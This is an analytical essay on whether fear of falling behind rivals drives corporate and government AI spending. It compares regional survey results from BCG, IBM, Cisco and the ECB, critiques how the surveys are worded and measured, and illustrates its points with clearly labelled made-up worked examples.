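# Fear of falling behind as a motive for AI spending: regional differences and the idea of an "AI race"

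## What counts as AI spending, and who is racing whom

Companies and governments spend money on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly because they expect a return and because they fear that rivals will get ahead if they hold back. People who cite this fear often speak of an *AI race*, meaning a contest with a finish line, a winner and losers. The *race narrative* is the public story that such a race is under way and that one's own side must win it. This story can influence spending whether or not it is accurate.

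The phrase "AI race" conflates at least three contests. A bank that buys a chatbot for its call centre, a company that trains the model behind the chatbot, and a government that wants such models built in its own country have different rivals, buy different things, and stand to lose different things. People often cite spending figures from one contest as evidence about another.

### Three contests

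Most companies that spend on AI are *adopters*, which buy or use AI in their business but do not build leading models. An insurer, for example, competes with other insurers and spends its AI budget on software, data preparation, staff training and consultants. These sums are small relative to revenue. *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, reports a survey of 2,360 executives, who expected their organisations to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026. The share was 2.1% in technology and 0.8% in industrials and real estate. An adopter that falls behind has higher costs or worse service than its competitors and loses customers to them, usually gradually, and it can often buy the same tools a year later. Its chief executive may face a more sudden loss, and half of the 640 chief executives in the sample believed that their job depended on getting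 AI right.

The companies that supply the adopters compete on a different scale. *Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, train the most capable models. Above all, they need *compute*, the computing power used to train and run a model. *Hyperscalers* buy chips, buildings and electricity for very large data centres, and rent out the computing power or use it themselves. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as the American "Big Four". Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei sell cloud services from China.

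It is hard to say which of these companies are rivals, because their roles overlap. Alphabet, which owns Google, is both a hyperscaler and a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. Marciniak points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) that one company can rent compute to a customer, invest in it and compete with it.

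A frontier developer pays for training before it knows what the model will earn, and it may lose customers if a competitor then releases a better one. This matters more if the market is *winner-take-all*, meaning that the leader gets nearly all the profit. *Open-weight models* make that outcome less likely, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without paying the developer for access. Brookings notes that most leading Chinese models are open-weight (it uses the looser term "open-source"), while most of the top American ones are closed and customers pay to use them. A hyperscaler risks either building too little and turning customers away, or building too much and being left with processors that lose their value within a few years.

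Then there are the states. Governments pay for research, military systems and public supercomputers, and they also use instruments that hardly show up in a budget, such as limits on chip exports. What losing would mean is much less settled here. At a congressional hearing that AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* describes, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of AI changing how countries fight wars and run governments, and of a future in which Beijing dominates the technology. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had something closer to market share in mind: if 80% of the world used American AI technology, the United States would have won. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote his test, but they count five US–China races:

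- inventing the most advanced AI;
- putting AI to work in the armed forces and intelligence services;
- spreading it through the economy;
- supplying the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards;
- a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both sides would do better to avoid.

A country could lead in one of these and trail in another. The American and Chinese governments may also have different goals. American companies often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at most mental work. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal.

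In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) accepts that the United States and China are in a real first-past-the-post contest. He argues that other countries are in a separate game, because none of them can realistically control every layer of the technology, from chips to cloud services to models. They can choose whom they depend on and bargain over the terms. Losing would mean depending on a supplier that can cut them off or dictate to them. Governments that want to avoid this speak of "AI sovereignty", which Stanford HAI defines as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI within its jurisdiction.

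Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests why the contests came to be confused. The leading companies are American and Chinese, and they are fighting over market share, where one company's gain is close to being another's loss. The essay calls it misleading to project that fight onto their countries, though it is easy to do. This criticism seems right for economic growth, because French hospitals and Korean factories can both become more productive with the same model. It is less clearly right for military power, where an advantage exists only relative to somebody else, and Späth's view of the two largest powers is strongest here. CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race* finds the United States ahead on capability and capital, China on cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine on battlefield use.

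### What the spending figures count

People use "AI spending" to describe four kinds of figures, and Marciniak warns that comparing incompatible ones can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is.

An adopter's *AI budget as a share of revenue* usually comes from a survey. BCG's version covers all the technology, data work, hiring, training and outside partners an organisation needs to benefit from AI. It is a rough estimate of future spending, because BCG asked executives how much they expected to invest and which range their annual revenue fell in.

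*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as data centres and chips. Companies publish their capex, which makes it more reliable than survey answers, but it covers more than AI. The $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend in 2026 also pays for robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Companies also define capex differently. Microsoft's quarterly figure of about $45.2 billion includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

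Capex matters partly because it reduces *free cash flow*, the cash that a company's operations bring in minus its capex. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, and that its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. Its net purchases of property and equipment therefore came to about $210.7 billion. For the last three of those months, Amazon (2026) also reported the highest operating margin in its history. A company can have a record margin and negative free cash flow at the same time because cash leaves when it pays for a data centre, while its accounts spread the cost over the building's useful life.

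A company with negative free cash flow must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep spending at that rate, but it can still be profitable and have plenty of cash. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, while the company held more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Expenses unrelated to AI also affect free cash flow. Alphabet's negative quarter, 王 notes, included a $5.2 billion payment for a European Union fine.

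Stanford HAI uses *private investment* to mean venture capital and similar funding that goes into AI companies, and puts the 2025 total at $344.7 billion. Its broader category, "corporate investment", adds acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings, for a total of $581.7 billion. This total differs from what corporations spend on AI, partly because the money in an acquisition goes to the acquired company's shareholders and may not pay for any new chips.

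Private AI investment in the United States was 23 times that in China in 2025 ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). This often-repeated comparison leaves out Chinese state-run investment funds, which by one estimate put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It also leaves out what hyperscalers in either country spend on their own data centres.

*Public programmes* are the hardest to compare. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion of American federal spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 and about $3.7 billion for the European countries it tracks, including Britain. The American figure covers money that agencies committed, $15.9 billion of it in research grants. The European figure excludes grants and includes many contracts at the maximum a government might spend. Contracts alone total $3.9 billion in America and $3.7 billion in Europe. This comparison is no more reliable, since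 the European number probably overstates what governments paid, but it shows how much of the fivefold gap comes from the method. Announced figures are even less precise. The Stargate data-centre venture, which OpenAI and its partners presented at the White House in 2025, came with a plan for "between $100 billion and $500 billion".

### One company, five totals

Halden Freight is a made-up haulage company with revenue of $10 billion. In one year it spends $60 million on AI software and rented compute, $40 million on AI training and consultants, $50 million on servers with AI chips, and another $350 million on lorries and warehouses. It also invests $30 million in a start-up that builds route-planning models. It sells a scheduling system to a transport ministry under an agreement that allows orders of up to $20 million. The ministry commits $5 million in the first year.

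| Measure | What enters it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI budget, as in a survey | Software, rented compute, training, consultants, servers | $150 million (1.5% of revenue) |
| Capex | Servers, lorries, warehouses | $400 million |
| Private investment in AI | The stake in the start-up | $30 million |
| Public spending, by contract ceiling | The ministry's maximum | $20 million |
| Public spending, by commitment | The ministry's first-year orders | $5 million |

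These totals are all correct, but small choices would change some of them. An executive who counted the start-up stake as part of the AI budget would report 1.8% of revenue. If Halden took the servers on a finance lease, its capex would fall to $350 million under a definition that counts only purchases but stay at $400 million under one like Microsoft's.

Adding the figures together can also count the same money more than once. If the start-up spends Halden's $30 million on renting compute, and the hyperscaler uses that rent to buy chips, the total includes the $30 million three times, as private investment, as a developer's compute bill and as capex.

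### Pressure and confidence

Halden's accounts don't show why it spent the money, so the only way to find out is to ask. BCG asked executives to choose the statement that best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. Two of the options were "Confident that AI will pay off" and "Pressured to act or risk falling behind". Spending is *confidence-led* if the main stated reason is that it will pay off, and *pressure-led* if the main stated reason is the risk of falling behind rivals.

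A company can easily have both motives. Suppose an AI system would cost Halden $10 million and save it $7 million. Halden should not buy it. Now suppose that a competitor already has the system, and Halden would lose customers worth $6 million in profit without it. The purchase is now worth $13 million, so Halden should go ahead. Neither the savings nor the threat would have justified the purchase alone. A survey that lets executives pick only one motive will miss the other.

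The example also suggests that confident and pressured executives judge an investment against different baselines. A confident executive compares the company after the investment with the company today, while a pressured one compares it with what the company would become if it did nothing while rivals invested. The pressured executive may be calculating just as coolly, since keeping a customer is a financial return like any other. A rival's success can increase both confidence and pressure, because it is evidence that the technology works and a reason to worry.

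An organisation's willingness to keep spending on AI is weak evidence of its motive. When BCG asked what organisations would do if AI failed to produce the desired financial results within twelve months, only 6% of respondents said they would pull back. Either fear of being the first to stop or patience with an investment that takes three years to pay off could explain that answer.

The reasons people give for AI spending also depend on who is speaking and to whom. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that "the opportunity remains extraordinary", and he probably would not have told them he was spending out of fear. A politician asking for public money has more reason to cite the fear of falling behind. Within companies, BCG found that chief executives were more convinced about AI than the executives around them.

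### "West" and "East"

BCG sorts its answers by region, and much of the discussion now uses its labels. Its "Global West" is the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Its "Global East" is India, Japan, Greater China (the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan) and a "Middle East and Africa" group (Morocco, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates).

This grouping is geographically odd, since Casablanca lies further west than Madrid. It is not much better politically, since Japan is a close American ally and Taiwan shares a category with China, which claims it. South Korea, Canada, Australia and all of Latin America are missing. Other surveys group countries differently. McKinsey, whose figures Stanford HAI reproduces, puts India among "developing markets" with South America and the Middle East, and keeps Greater China separate.

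The labels also hide differences within each group. The share of chief executives who felt pressured was slightly higher in Japan than in continental Europe (20% against 19%), although Japan counts as East. Some national samples are small. One market supplied 506 of the 2,360 respondents and another only 30. If chief executives were as common in that smaller sample as in the whole survey, it would include about eight of them.

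## How far executives in each region say fear of rivals drives their spending

The best-known regional figures on fear of falling behind come from BCG's survey of 640 chief executives. BCG asked them, "Which of the following best reflects how you feel about investing in AI?" and allowed each only one answer. BCG published the shares for the confident and the pressured answers. The last column of the table is 100 minus the sum of those two.

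| Region | "Confident that AI will pay off" | "Pressured to act or risk falling behind" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| United States | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Europe (France, Germany, Italy, Spain) | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% | 19% |
| India | 76% | 3% | 21% |

BCG headed its chart of these figures "CEOs in Asia express confidence, while those in the West feel pressure", and journalists repeated the contrast. Chivers (2026), in *Global CEOs plan to keep spending on AI*, wrote that many chief executives in the United States, Britain and Europe were investing partly to avoid falling behind. In BCG's figures, roughly a fifth to a quarter of them felt mainly pressured. More chief executives chose confidence than pressure in every region, including Britain, the least confident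 of the seven, where 44% chose confidence and 26% chose pressure. If each region's share of the chief executives matches its share of the whole sample, about 17% of the 640 felt mainly pressured.

The word "partly" may well be right, but a question that allows only one answer cannot confirm it.

The chart also places the regions on a single line from "more pressure-led" to "more value-led", but a region with fewer pressured chief executives doesn't necessarily have more confident ones. Chief executives in Japan and Greater China were about equally confident (70% and 73%), yet 20% felt pressured in Japan and 8% in Greater China. The line also leaves out the 30% in Britain who chose neither answer.

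The question is also about feelings, but in its press release BCG treated the "pressured" answer as a reason organisations invest. A chief executive can feel pressured and still approve only projects with a good expected return. The answer also does not mention rivals. Shareholders, a board or constant AI news could make someone feel "pressured to act", and BCG suggests investor scrutiny as one reason for the higher Western figures. The share of British chief executives who mainly feared competitors could therefore be lower than 26%.

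Chief executives chose the confident answer more often (62%) than non-technical executives below top management (48%). BCG says top executives may underestimate how hard AI is to introduce. It broke down only the confident answer by job, so it is unclear whether the managers who run AI projects feel more pressure than their chief executives or are just less enthusiastic.

### India and Greater China against the rest

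Japan's results are close to Europe's, which fits poorly with a contrast between East and West. The samples are also small, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance in who answered.

BCG did not publish the number of chief executives in each region, so any calculation has to assume it. Chief executives made up 27% of all respondents. If that share held in every region, there were about 55 each in Britain, India and Japan, about 60 in Greater China and about 135 in the United States. Weighting the regional confidence figures by these estimates gives an average of 61%, close to the 62% for all chief executives. This supports the estimates only weakly, because quite different counts could give a similar average.

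The standard error of a share is the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share among everyone the sample represents. If a share *p* of *n* people give some answer, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is √(0.26 × 0.74/55), or 5.9 percentage points, for Britain and √(0.03 × 0.97/55), or 2.3 points, for India. The standard error of the gap between the two countries is √(5.9² + 2.3²), or about 6.3 points. A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to come from chance alone.

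| Comparison | Gap in pressured share | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and India | 23 points | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| US and Greater China | 15 points | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Japan and Greater China | 12 points | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| US and Japan | 3 points | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| UK and US | 3 points | 6.9 | 0.4 |

The true gap between Britain and India is very unlikely to be zero, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 points. The gap between the United States and Japan is less than half its standard error, so the survey is not evidence that American chief executives feel more pressure than Japanese ones.

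In a sample of 55, one chief executive is 2% and two are 4%, so India's 3% isn't possible. Unless BCG weighted the answers, the Indian sample must have been a slightly different size, perhaps 60 with two of them pressured. The gap between Britain and India doesn't depend on such details. With half as many chief executives in each country, it would still be about two and a half standard errors. It is also the widest gap among 21 possible pairs, and the widest of many gaps is usually due partly to luck. But if the true figure were 17% in all seven regions, the widest gap would typically be only around ten points.

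Most of the reported East–West difference in pressure comes from India and Greater China. On the same assumed counts, about 6% of chief executives in those two regions felt mainly pressured, compared with about 20% across the other five. Without India and Greater China, the East averages 17% and the West 22%. That five-point gap has a standard error of 3.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

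The regions divide differently on confidence. Japanese chief executives were 18 points more confident than American ones (standard error about 7.5), so Japan does group with its "Eastern" neighbours on this measure. Europe, at 61%, is hard to tell apart from the Middle East and Africa, at 63%.

All of this assumes that the respondents are a random sample of the chief executives in their region. Surveys of senior executives seldom have random samples, and the formula cannot correct for overrepresentation of people with an interest in AI.

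### Budgets, and the 94% who would carry on

The same survey is also the source of a much-repeated figure for the growth in AI budgets. They rose from about 0.6% of revenue in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and executives expected them to reach 1.7% in 2026. BCG questioned a different number of people each year (1,406, then 1,803, then 2,360), so part of the change may reflect who took part, although it reports that the companies' average revenue barely changed.

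The doubling was uneven. Insurers and energy companies planned to go from 0.6% to 1.9%, while industrial and real-estate companies planned to go from 0.7% to 0.8%. A general fear of missing out on AI would not explain this difference. Fear of particular rivals might, since insurers compete with other insurers, but so might a difference in what AI can do for each business. BCG split the budgets by industry and the answers about pressure by region, so the figures do not show whether pressured chief executives spend more. However, British companies, with the most pressured chief executives, were also the least likely to plan AI investments above $50 million, according to Computer Weekly's *CEOs are taking the lead on AI initiatives*.

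The other figure, 94%, is the share of respondents who did not say they would pull back if AI did not pay off in 2026. BCG's press release, Chivers and Computer Weekly all attribute it to chief executives, but on the slide that gives the question, the figure covers all 2,360 respondents, about a quarter of whom were chief executives. The 94% consists of 24% who would add resources or hire outside experts and 70% who would "stay the course" or "make strategic changes". That 70% could include executives who planned to scrap half their company's AI projects and put the money into better ones.

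The condition in the question was also mild, since an investment can miss its target for one year and still make money. The answers therefore do not show that 94% would spend regardless of returns.

### Why other surveys find two-thirds

Fear seems far more common in two other large surveys of chief executives. *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), from the IBM Institute for Business Value, reports on a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries that IBM and Oxford Economics ran early in 2025. Of these, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, 65% of 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries feared that their business was missing out on opportunities because of a lack of investment. Cisco surveyed companies with at least 250 employees in January 2026,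 according to Middle East News 247.

Both figures are nearly four times the roughly 17% who called themselves mainly pressured in BCG's survey. These numbers measure different things, though people often quote them as if they were equivalent.

IBM's statement is about "some technologies", which need not include AI. A chief executive who had bought one speculative system out of fear, and had a sound business case for everything else, could truthfully agree with it. The 64% is also a share of chief executives, not of their spending. The title of Mousicos (2025), *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM*, misses both distinctions. A year later, Newswav's *PH firms rush AI spending over fear of falling behind* made the same mistake in reporting IBM's next study, in which 73% of Philippine chief executives said they were investing in "some technologies" before fully understanding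 their value.

Cisco's statement concerns missed opportunities and too little investment, and does not mention rivals. A chief executive who is sure that AI pays has good reason to worry about investing too little in it. Many of Cisco's 65% would probably have chosen "Confident that AI will pay off" if asked the other question. In the same survey, 91% had become more optimistic about AI's potential over the previous year, and 60% said that AI had exceeded their expectations.

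The wording changed again when others reported it. CXO Insight ME's *New Cisco research reveals CEOs' AI optimism hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of chief executives see AI adoption as mandatory for modern business. CIO Dive reports that the same 69% see it as essential to remaining competitive, which sounds much more like fear of a rival.

CXO Insight ME also reports that the share worrying about underinvestment rose from 53% to 65% in a year, but the rise may be due to a difference in wording. In 2025, Cisco found that 53% feared they were losing competitive advantage through a lack of investment in technology, while two-thirds worried about opportunity costs. The 2026 statement mentions missed opportunities, so it seems closer to the second of these. If the two-thirds figure is the right comparison, the worry did not grow.

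The form of a question affects the answers, even when the subject stays the same. Suppose 100 chief executives have the mixture of motives below. They first say whether they agree that fear of falling behind drives some of their AI spending, then choose the one answer that best describes how they feel.

| Motive | Chief executives | Agree that fear drives some spending | Single best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
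| Confidence only | 20 | No | Confident |
| Both, with confidence stronger | 45 | Yes | Confident |
| Both, with fear stronger | 10 | Yes | Pressured |
| Fear only | 10 | Yes | Pressured |
| Neither | 15 | No | Another answer |

On the agree/disagree question, 65% are classed as driven by fear, compared with 20% on the forced choice. The difference is the 45 people who have both motives but are driven more by confidence. They agree that fear drives them, but choose confidence when they have to pick one.

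The numbers above are made up, but IBM's results show that many real chief executives must be motivated by both fear and expected returns. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that 64% had invested early for fear of falling behind, and 85% expected their large-scale AI investments in efficiency to have earned a positive return by 2027. If all the chief executives answered both questions, at least 49% must have agreed with both, because the two shares add up to 149%. Similarly, 65% said they chose AI projects by expected return, so at least 29% did so while also making some investments out of fear.

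The way people answer surveys probably widens the difference. Respondents tend to agree with the statements they are shown, which raises results like IBM's. Chief executives may also avoid choosing the word "pressured" because it is unflattering, which would lower results like BCG's. The tendency to agree has limits, since only 37% of chief executives in IBM's survey agreed that it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology.

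The two methods differ most for India. IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long-Term Innovation* (2025) reports 69% agreement with the falling-behind statement there, while only 3% of Indian chief executives gave the pressured answer in BCG's forced choice. IBM (2025) found 62% agreement in Britain and Ireland, while BCG's figure for Britain was 26%. India therefore ranks slightly above Britain and Ireland in IBM's results but well below Britain in BCG's.

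The seven-point gap is too small to show that Indian chief executives are more fearful. IBM's samples average about 60 people per country, which would give the gap a standard error of nearly nine points. But IBM's figures don't support the idea that fear of falling behind is rare in India either. More likely, the fear is about equally common in both countries, and Indian chief executives are so confident about AI that fear seldom comes first. The forced choice records how often fear outranks confidence, so a low figure for pressure can mean little fear, or a good deal of fear and even more confidence.

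American Banker's *Exclusive research* reports why American banks and credit unions invest in AI. Among national banks, 68% named the automation of workflows, 62% lower operating costs and 50% competition with other banks. These shares add up to 180%, so many banks must have named more than one reason. The 50% who named competition is about twice the 23% of American chief executives who called themselves mainly pressured. The difference may partly reflect the option to give several answers, and banks may also differ from other companies. Some of the banks that named competition may not be afraid of falling behind, since a bank that invests to "outpace" its competitors may be hoping to get ahead.

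An agree/disagree question can show whether fear plays any part in AI spending, but only if it covers both AI and rivals, and neither IBM's nor Cisco's does. Showing whether a company's spending is driven mainly by pressure requires some kind of ranking, so the forced choice is the better guide for that. Neither method shows how much a company would have spent without the fear.

### The sellers' interest

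The companies behind all three surveys gain if chief executives believe that AI is profitable or fear being late to adopt it. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, IBM sells AI software, cloud computing and consulting, and Cisco sells the networks that connect AI systems.

The reports encourage both beliefs. In the foreword to IBM's report, the company's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes that leaders who are not using AI "are making a conscious business decision not to compete". BCG warns companies that have not made AI a top-three priority that an "AI-first competitor" may take their market share. Cisco, which sells infrastructure, lists upgrading infrastructure as chief executives' first priority for 2026.

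The answers can still be accurate even though the companies that ran the surveys sell AI. IBM Institute for Business Value also published the unflattering finding that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return, and it advised chief executives to ignore the fear of missing out and concentrate on returns. The sellers' interest matters most for the overall levels, because the choice of wording can move a result from 17% to 65%. It matters less for the differences between regions, because each seller asked everyone the same question and would have little reason to exaggerate fear in Britain but not in India.

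### What central banks have asked

Central banks have no AI to sell and survey far more companies, but their questions about motives usually leave out rivals. At the end of 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) used its regular survey on company finances to ask euro-area companies why they used AI. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that they mainly wanted to improve their core business or supporting processes. Far fewer named lower staff costs, research or new products. Keeping up with competitors was not among the options, so these results can't show whether companies felt that pressure. But 30% of the companies that did not use AI said it was not useful to them, so any pressure they felt from rivals had not been enough to make them adopt it.

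Economists have looked for pressure from rivals indirectly, using the same survey's question about how many similar firms each company thought were investing in AI. *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) compared companies that used AI intensively with those that used it moderately or rarely. Companies whose estimate of the share of peers investing was ten percentage points higher were about 1.9 percentage points more likely to be intensive users. The link was strongest in information technology and professional services, and was not significant in manufacturing or retail and wholesale trade.

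The economists call this "peer pressure" and attribute it to fear of a competitive disadvantage. However, the companies had only estimated what others were doing and had not said that they were afraid. Companies that are enthusiastic about AI may also be more likely to notice others using it. The pattern among sectors has more than one possible explanation too, because competitors move fastest in information technology and AI is also easiest to use there.

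In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with about 3,300 companies in the ECB's survey. They told a randomly chosen group what share of comparable companies in their own country had already invested in AI, then asked all the companies about their plans. Because the group was random, a difference between the groups could not be explained by enthusiasts overestimating everyone else's enthusiasm. When a company raised its estimate of the share of domestic peers that would invest by one percentage point, it raised its own planned rate of AI investment by 0.57 points. UCLA Anderson Review describes an earlier experiment by some of the same economists with the Bank of Italy, in which factories began installing or upgrading robots after learning that they were behind their competitors.

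These experiments are better evidence that rivals influence investment than what chief executives say about their feelings. They are less informative about fear, since news of rivals' investment can raise confidence as well as pressure. The ECB experiment is also relevant to the idea of a race between countries, because expecting more foreign peers to invest in AI had no detectable effect on companies' own plans.

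## Why the reported pressure differs, and whether it raises spending

BCG explains in one sentence why chief executives feel more pressured in some regions than in others, but at least five other explanations are possible. Japan is a useful check on all of them because its chief executives are similar to Greater China's in confidence and to Europe's in pressure. Any explanation based only on a difference between East and West will therefore be wrong about Japan on either confidence or pressure.

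### Explanations for the regional gap

BCG suggested, without offering data, that investors may scrutinise companies more closely in the West, where short-term pressure from the stock market affects decisions. If so, the heads of listed companies should feel more pressured than those of family-owned or state-owned companies in the same country, but BCG has not published that comparison. Scrutiny could also delay AI spending, since investors who want higher profits this year give a company a reason to postpone an AI project that will take three years to pay off.

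Investors and boards can ultimately replace chief executives, so chief executives' fear for their jobs is a rough test of this explanation. Half of them worldwide thought their job depended on getting AI right. The share was 70% in Japan, which BCG's Japanese press release, *企業は 2026 年に AI 投資を倍増、うち 30％以上を AI エージェントに充てる計画* (2026), calls the highest of any market. Tredger (2026), in *AI investment expected to surge in 2026*, gives 71% for Africa (Morocco and South Africa). This fear therefore seems most common outside the West, but only 15% of chief executives in the Middle East and Africa felt mainly pressured. The fear may also not be acute, since getting bottom-line value from AI ranks only ninth in an index of chief executives' worries in BCG's *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night but It Should* (2026).

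Public attitudes to AI may also help explain the difference. Sylvain Duranton, who heads BCG's technology division, told Computer Weekly that European and American companies face more scepticism among their workers and potentially more regulation. This scepticism should mainly lower executives' confidence. It would raise the share who feel pressured only indirectly, when executives who doubt the returns see rivals spending anyway. Britain fits this explanation, with the least confidence and the most pressure. But Duranton was speaking from experience, and testing his idea would require surveying workers in the same companies.

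British scepticism may also be fading. In Deloitte's December 2025 survey of British finance chiefs, 59% of the largest businesses had become more optimistic over the previous year about AI's potential to improve their own performance, up from 39% in late 2024, according to Treasury Today's *UK CFOs upbeat on tech investment* (2026). These figures show how many became more optimistic, not how optimistic they were, so Britain could still be the least confident region. In BCG's survey, 82% of chief executives worldwide had become more optimistic too.

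Growth prospects could matter because a company in a fast-growing market can gain customers without taking them from rivals. A rival's AI system is less of a threat there, and the company's own system has more new business to handle. This would explain why so few Indian chief executives feel pressured. It also fits Japan's 20%, since the Japanese economy has grown slowly for decades, but it doesn't explain why 70% of Japanese chief executives are confident. Confidence in AI doesn't seem to just reflect general optimism about business. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) reports that only 30% of chief executives worldwide were confident about their revenue growth in 2026, about half the share who told BCG that AI would pay off.

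Who makes the decisions may also matter. Only 55% of Indian chief executives lead on AI, against 72% worldwide, according to The Hans India's *88% Indian Leaders are optimistic of AI delivering positive ROI Gains*. Chief executives who leave AI decisions to their technology chief may feel less pressure about them, which would fit India, where only 3% feel pressured. Japan also fits, because 88% of its chief executives lead on AI and 20% feel pressured. Britain does not, because its chief executives are less involved in AI decisions than their peers abroad but feel the most pressure. Leading on AI does not explain confidence either, since Indian chief executives are the most confident.

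National habits in answering surveys are harder to rule out. In some countries people may lean towards positive or emphatic answers whatever the subject, and a forced choice limits this but doesn't prevent it. Such a habit may have inflated the African results. BCG classed 42% of African chief executives as "trailblazers", its name for the most committed group, against 14% in the European Union. The African sample, drawn from Morocco and South Africa, made up 8% of all respondents. If chief executives were as common in it as in the whole survey, it included about 23 of the roughly 96 trailblazers worldwide, or nearly a quarter. Companies there may really be that far ahead, but an unusual sample or a habit of emphatic answers seems more likely.

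India's answers are less uniform. Companies there had trained 36% of their workforce in AI, compared with 44% worldwide, and Indian chief executives were less likely than others to say they lead on AI. Respondents who always chose the flattering answer would not have produced either result.

Finally, BCG may have surveyed different kinds of companies in different countries. Property companies plan to spend a far smaller share of their revenue on AI than technology companies do, so a sample with many of them would look cautious in any country. BCG has not published the mix of company sizes and sectors by country, but sector alone is unlikely to explain the widest gap, between Britain's 26% and India's 3%. If it did, each sector would have the same share reporting pressure in both countries. That share would have to be at least 26% in some sectors and 3% or less in others, and the two samples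 would need almost opposite mixes of sectors. Smaller gaps, such as the three points between Britain and the United States, could come from smaller differences in the mix.

Growth prospects seem the best of these explanations for the low pressure in India, though the evidence is limited. BCG could test several of the others by using answers it already has to compare chief executives in companies of the same size and sector.

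### Pressure and planned spending

In BCG's survey, the most pressured regions had the smallest AI budgets, the opposite of what one might expect if fear of falling behind makes companies spend more. The table compares the share of chief executives who felt pressured with the share of companies that planned to spend more than $50 million on AI in 2026.

| Region | Chief executives who felt mainly pressured | Companies planning to spend over $50 million |
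|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26% | 24% |
| Japan | 20% | 53% |
| Europe | 19% | 38% |
| Middle East and Africa | 15% | about 50% |
| Greater China | 8% | 68% |

Computer Weekly reports the spending figures for four of the regions. The figure for the Middle East and Africa is the average of Computer Weekly's 41% for the Middle East and Tredger's 59% for Africa, weighted by the number of respondents.

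The correlation between the two columns is about −0.9, where −1 would mean that spending fell in a straight line as pressure rose. But the table covers only five regions and omits the United States, the largest market in the survey, and India, where reported pressure was lowest. If few Indian companies planned to spend $50 million, the correlation would be much weaker.

Even a perfect correlation between regions would not show that pressure makes a company spend less. The main problem is that the $50 million threshold is the same for companies of every size. At the average planned rate of 1.7% of revenue, a company needs revenue of about $2.9 billion to reach it. Halden Freight, the made-up haulier with revenue of $10 billion, would reach it by spending 0.5%, while a company with revenue of $500 million would have to spend 10%. Apotheker's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* reports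 that the vast majority of the surveyed companies have revenue above $500 million. The second column may therefore mostly reflect the size of the companies in each sample.

Company size can even reverse the relationship. Suppose two countries have 100 companies each, and pressure makes large and small companies alike *more* likely to spend over $50 million.

| Type of company | Number in country A | Number in country B | Share spending over $50 million |
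|---|---|---|---|
| Large, pressured | 5 | 10 | 80% |
| Large, not pressured | 15 | 70 | 60% |
| Small, pressured | 20 | 0 | 10% |
| Small, not pressured | 60 | 20 | 5% |

In country A, 25 companies feel pressured and 18 spend over $50 million (4 + 9 + 2 + 3). In country B, 10 feel pressured and 51 spend that much (8 + 42 + 0 + 1). Pressure raised spending among companies of every size, but country B still has more big spenders because it has more large companies.

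Large companies do adopt AI more readily. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), working with OpenAI, linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations, to the finances of American public companies. They report that adopters were larger, more valuable and spent relatively more on research than non-adopters. It would be surprising if 59% of home-grown companies in Morocco and South Africa were large enough to spend $50 million each. BCG asked for revenue "globally", so some of these executives may work for local branches of multinationals and have reported the whole group's figures.

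Low spending on AI may also produce the pressure, because a chief executive whose company has spent little has more reason to worry about falling behind.

BCG's division of chief executives into three types can't be used to show that anxiety reduces investment. Only 19% of the anxious "followers" planned to spend over $50 million, compared with 65% of the confident "trailblazers". But BCG formed these groups with a statistical method that sorts people by their similarity on five variables, including the share of the company's transformation budget that went to AI and the chief executive's state of mind about AI. Heavy investors therefore ended up among the trailblazers partly because they invested heavily.

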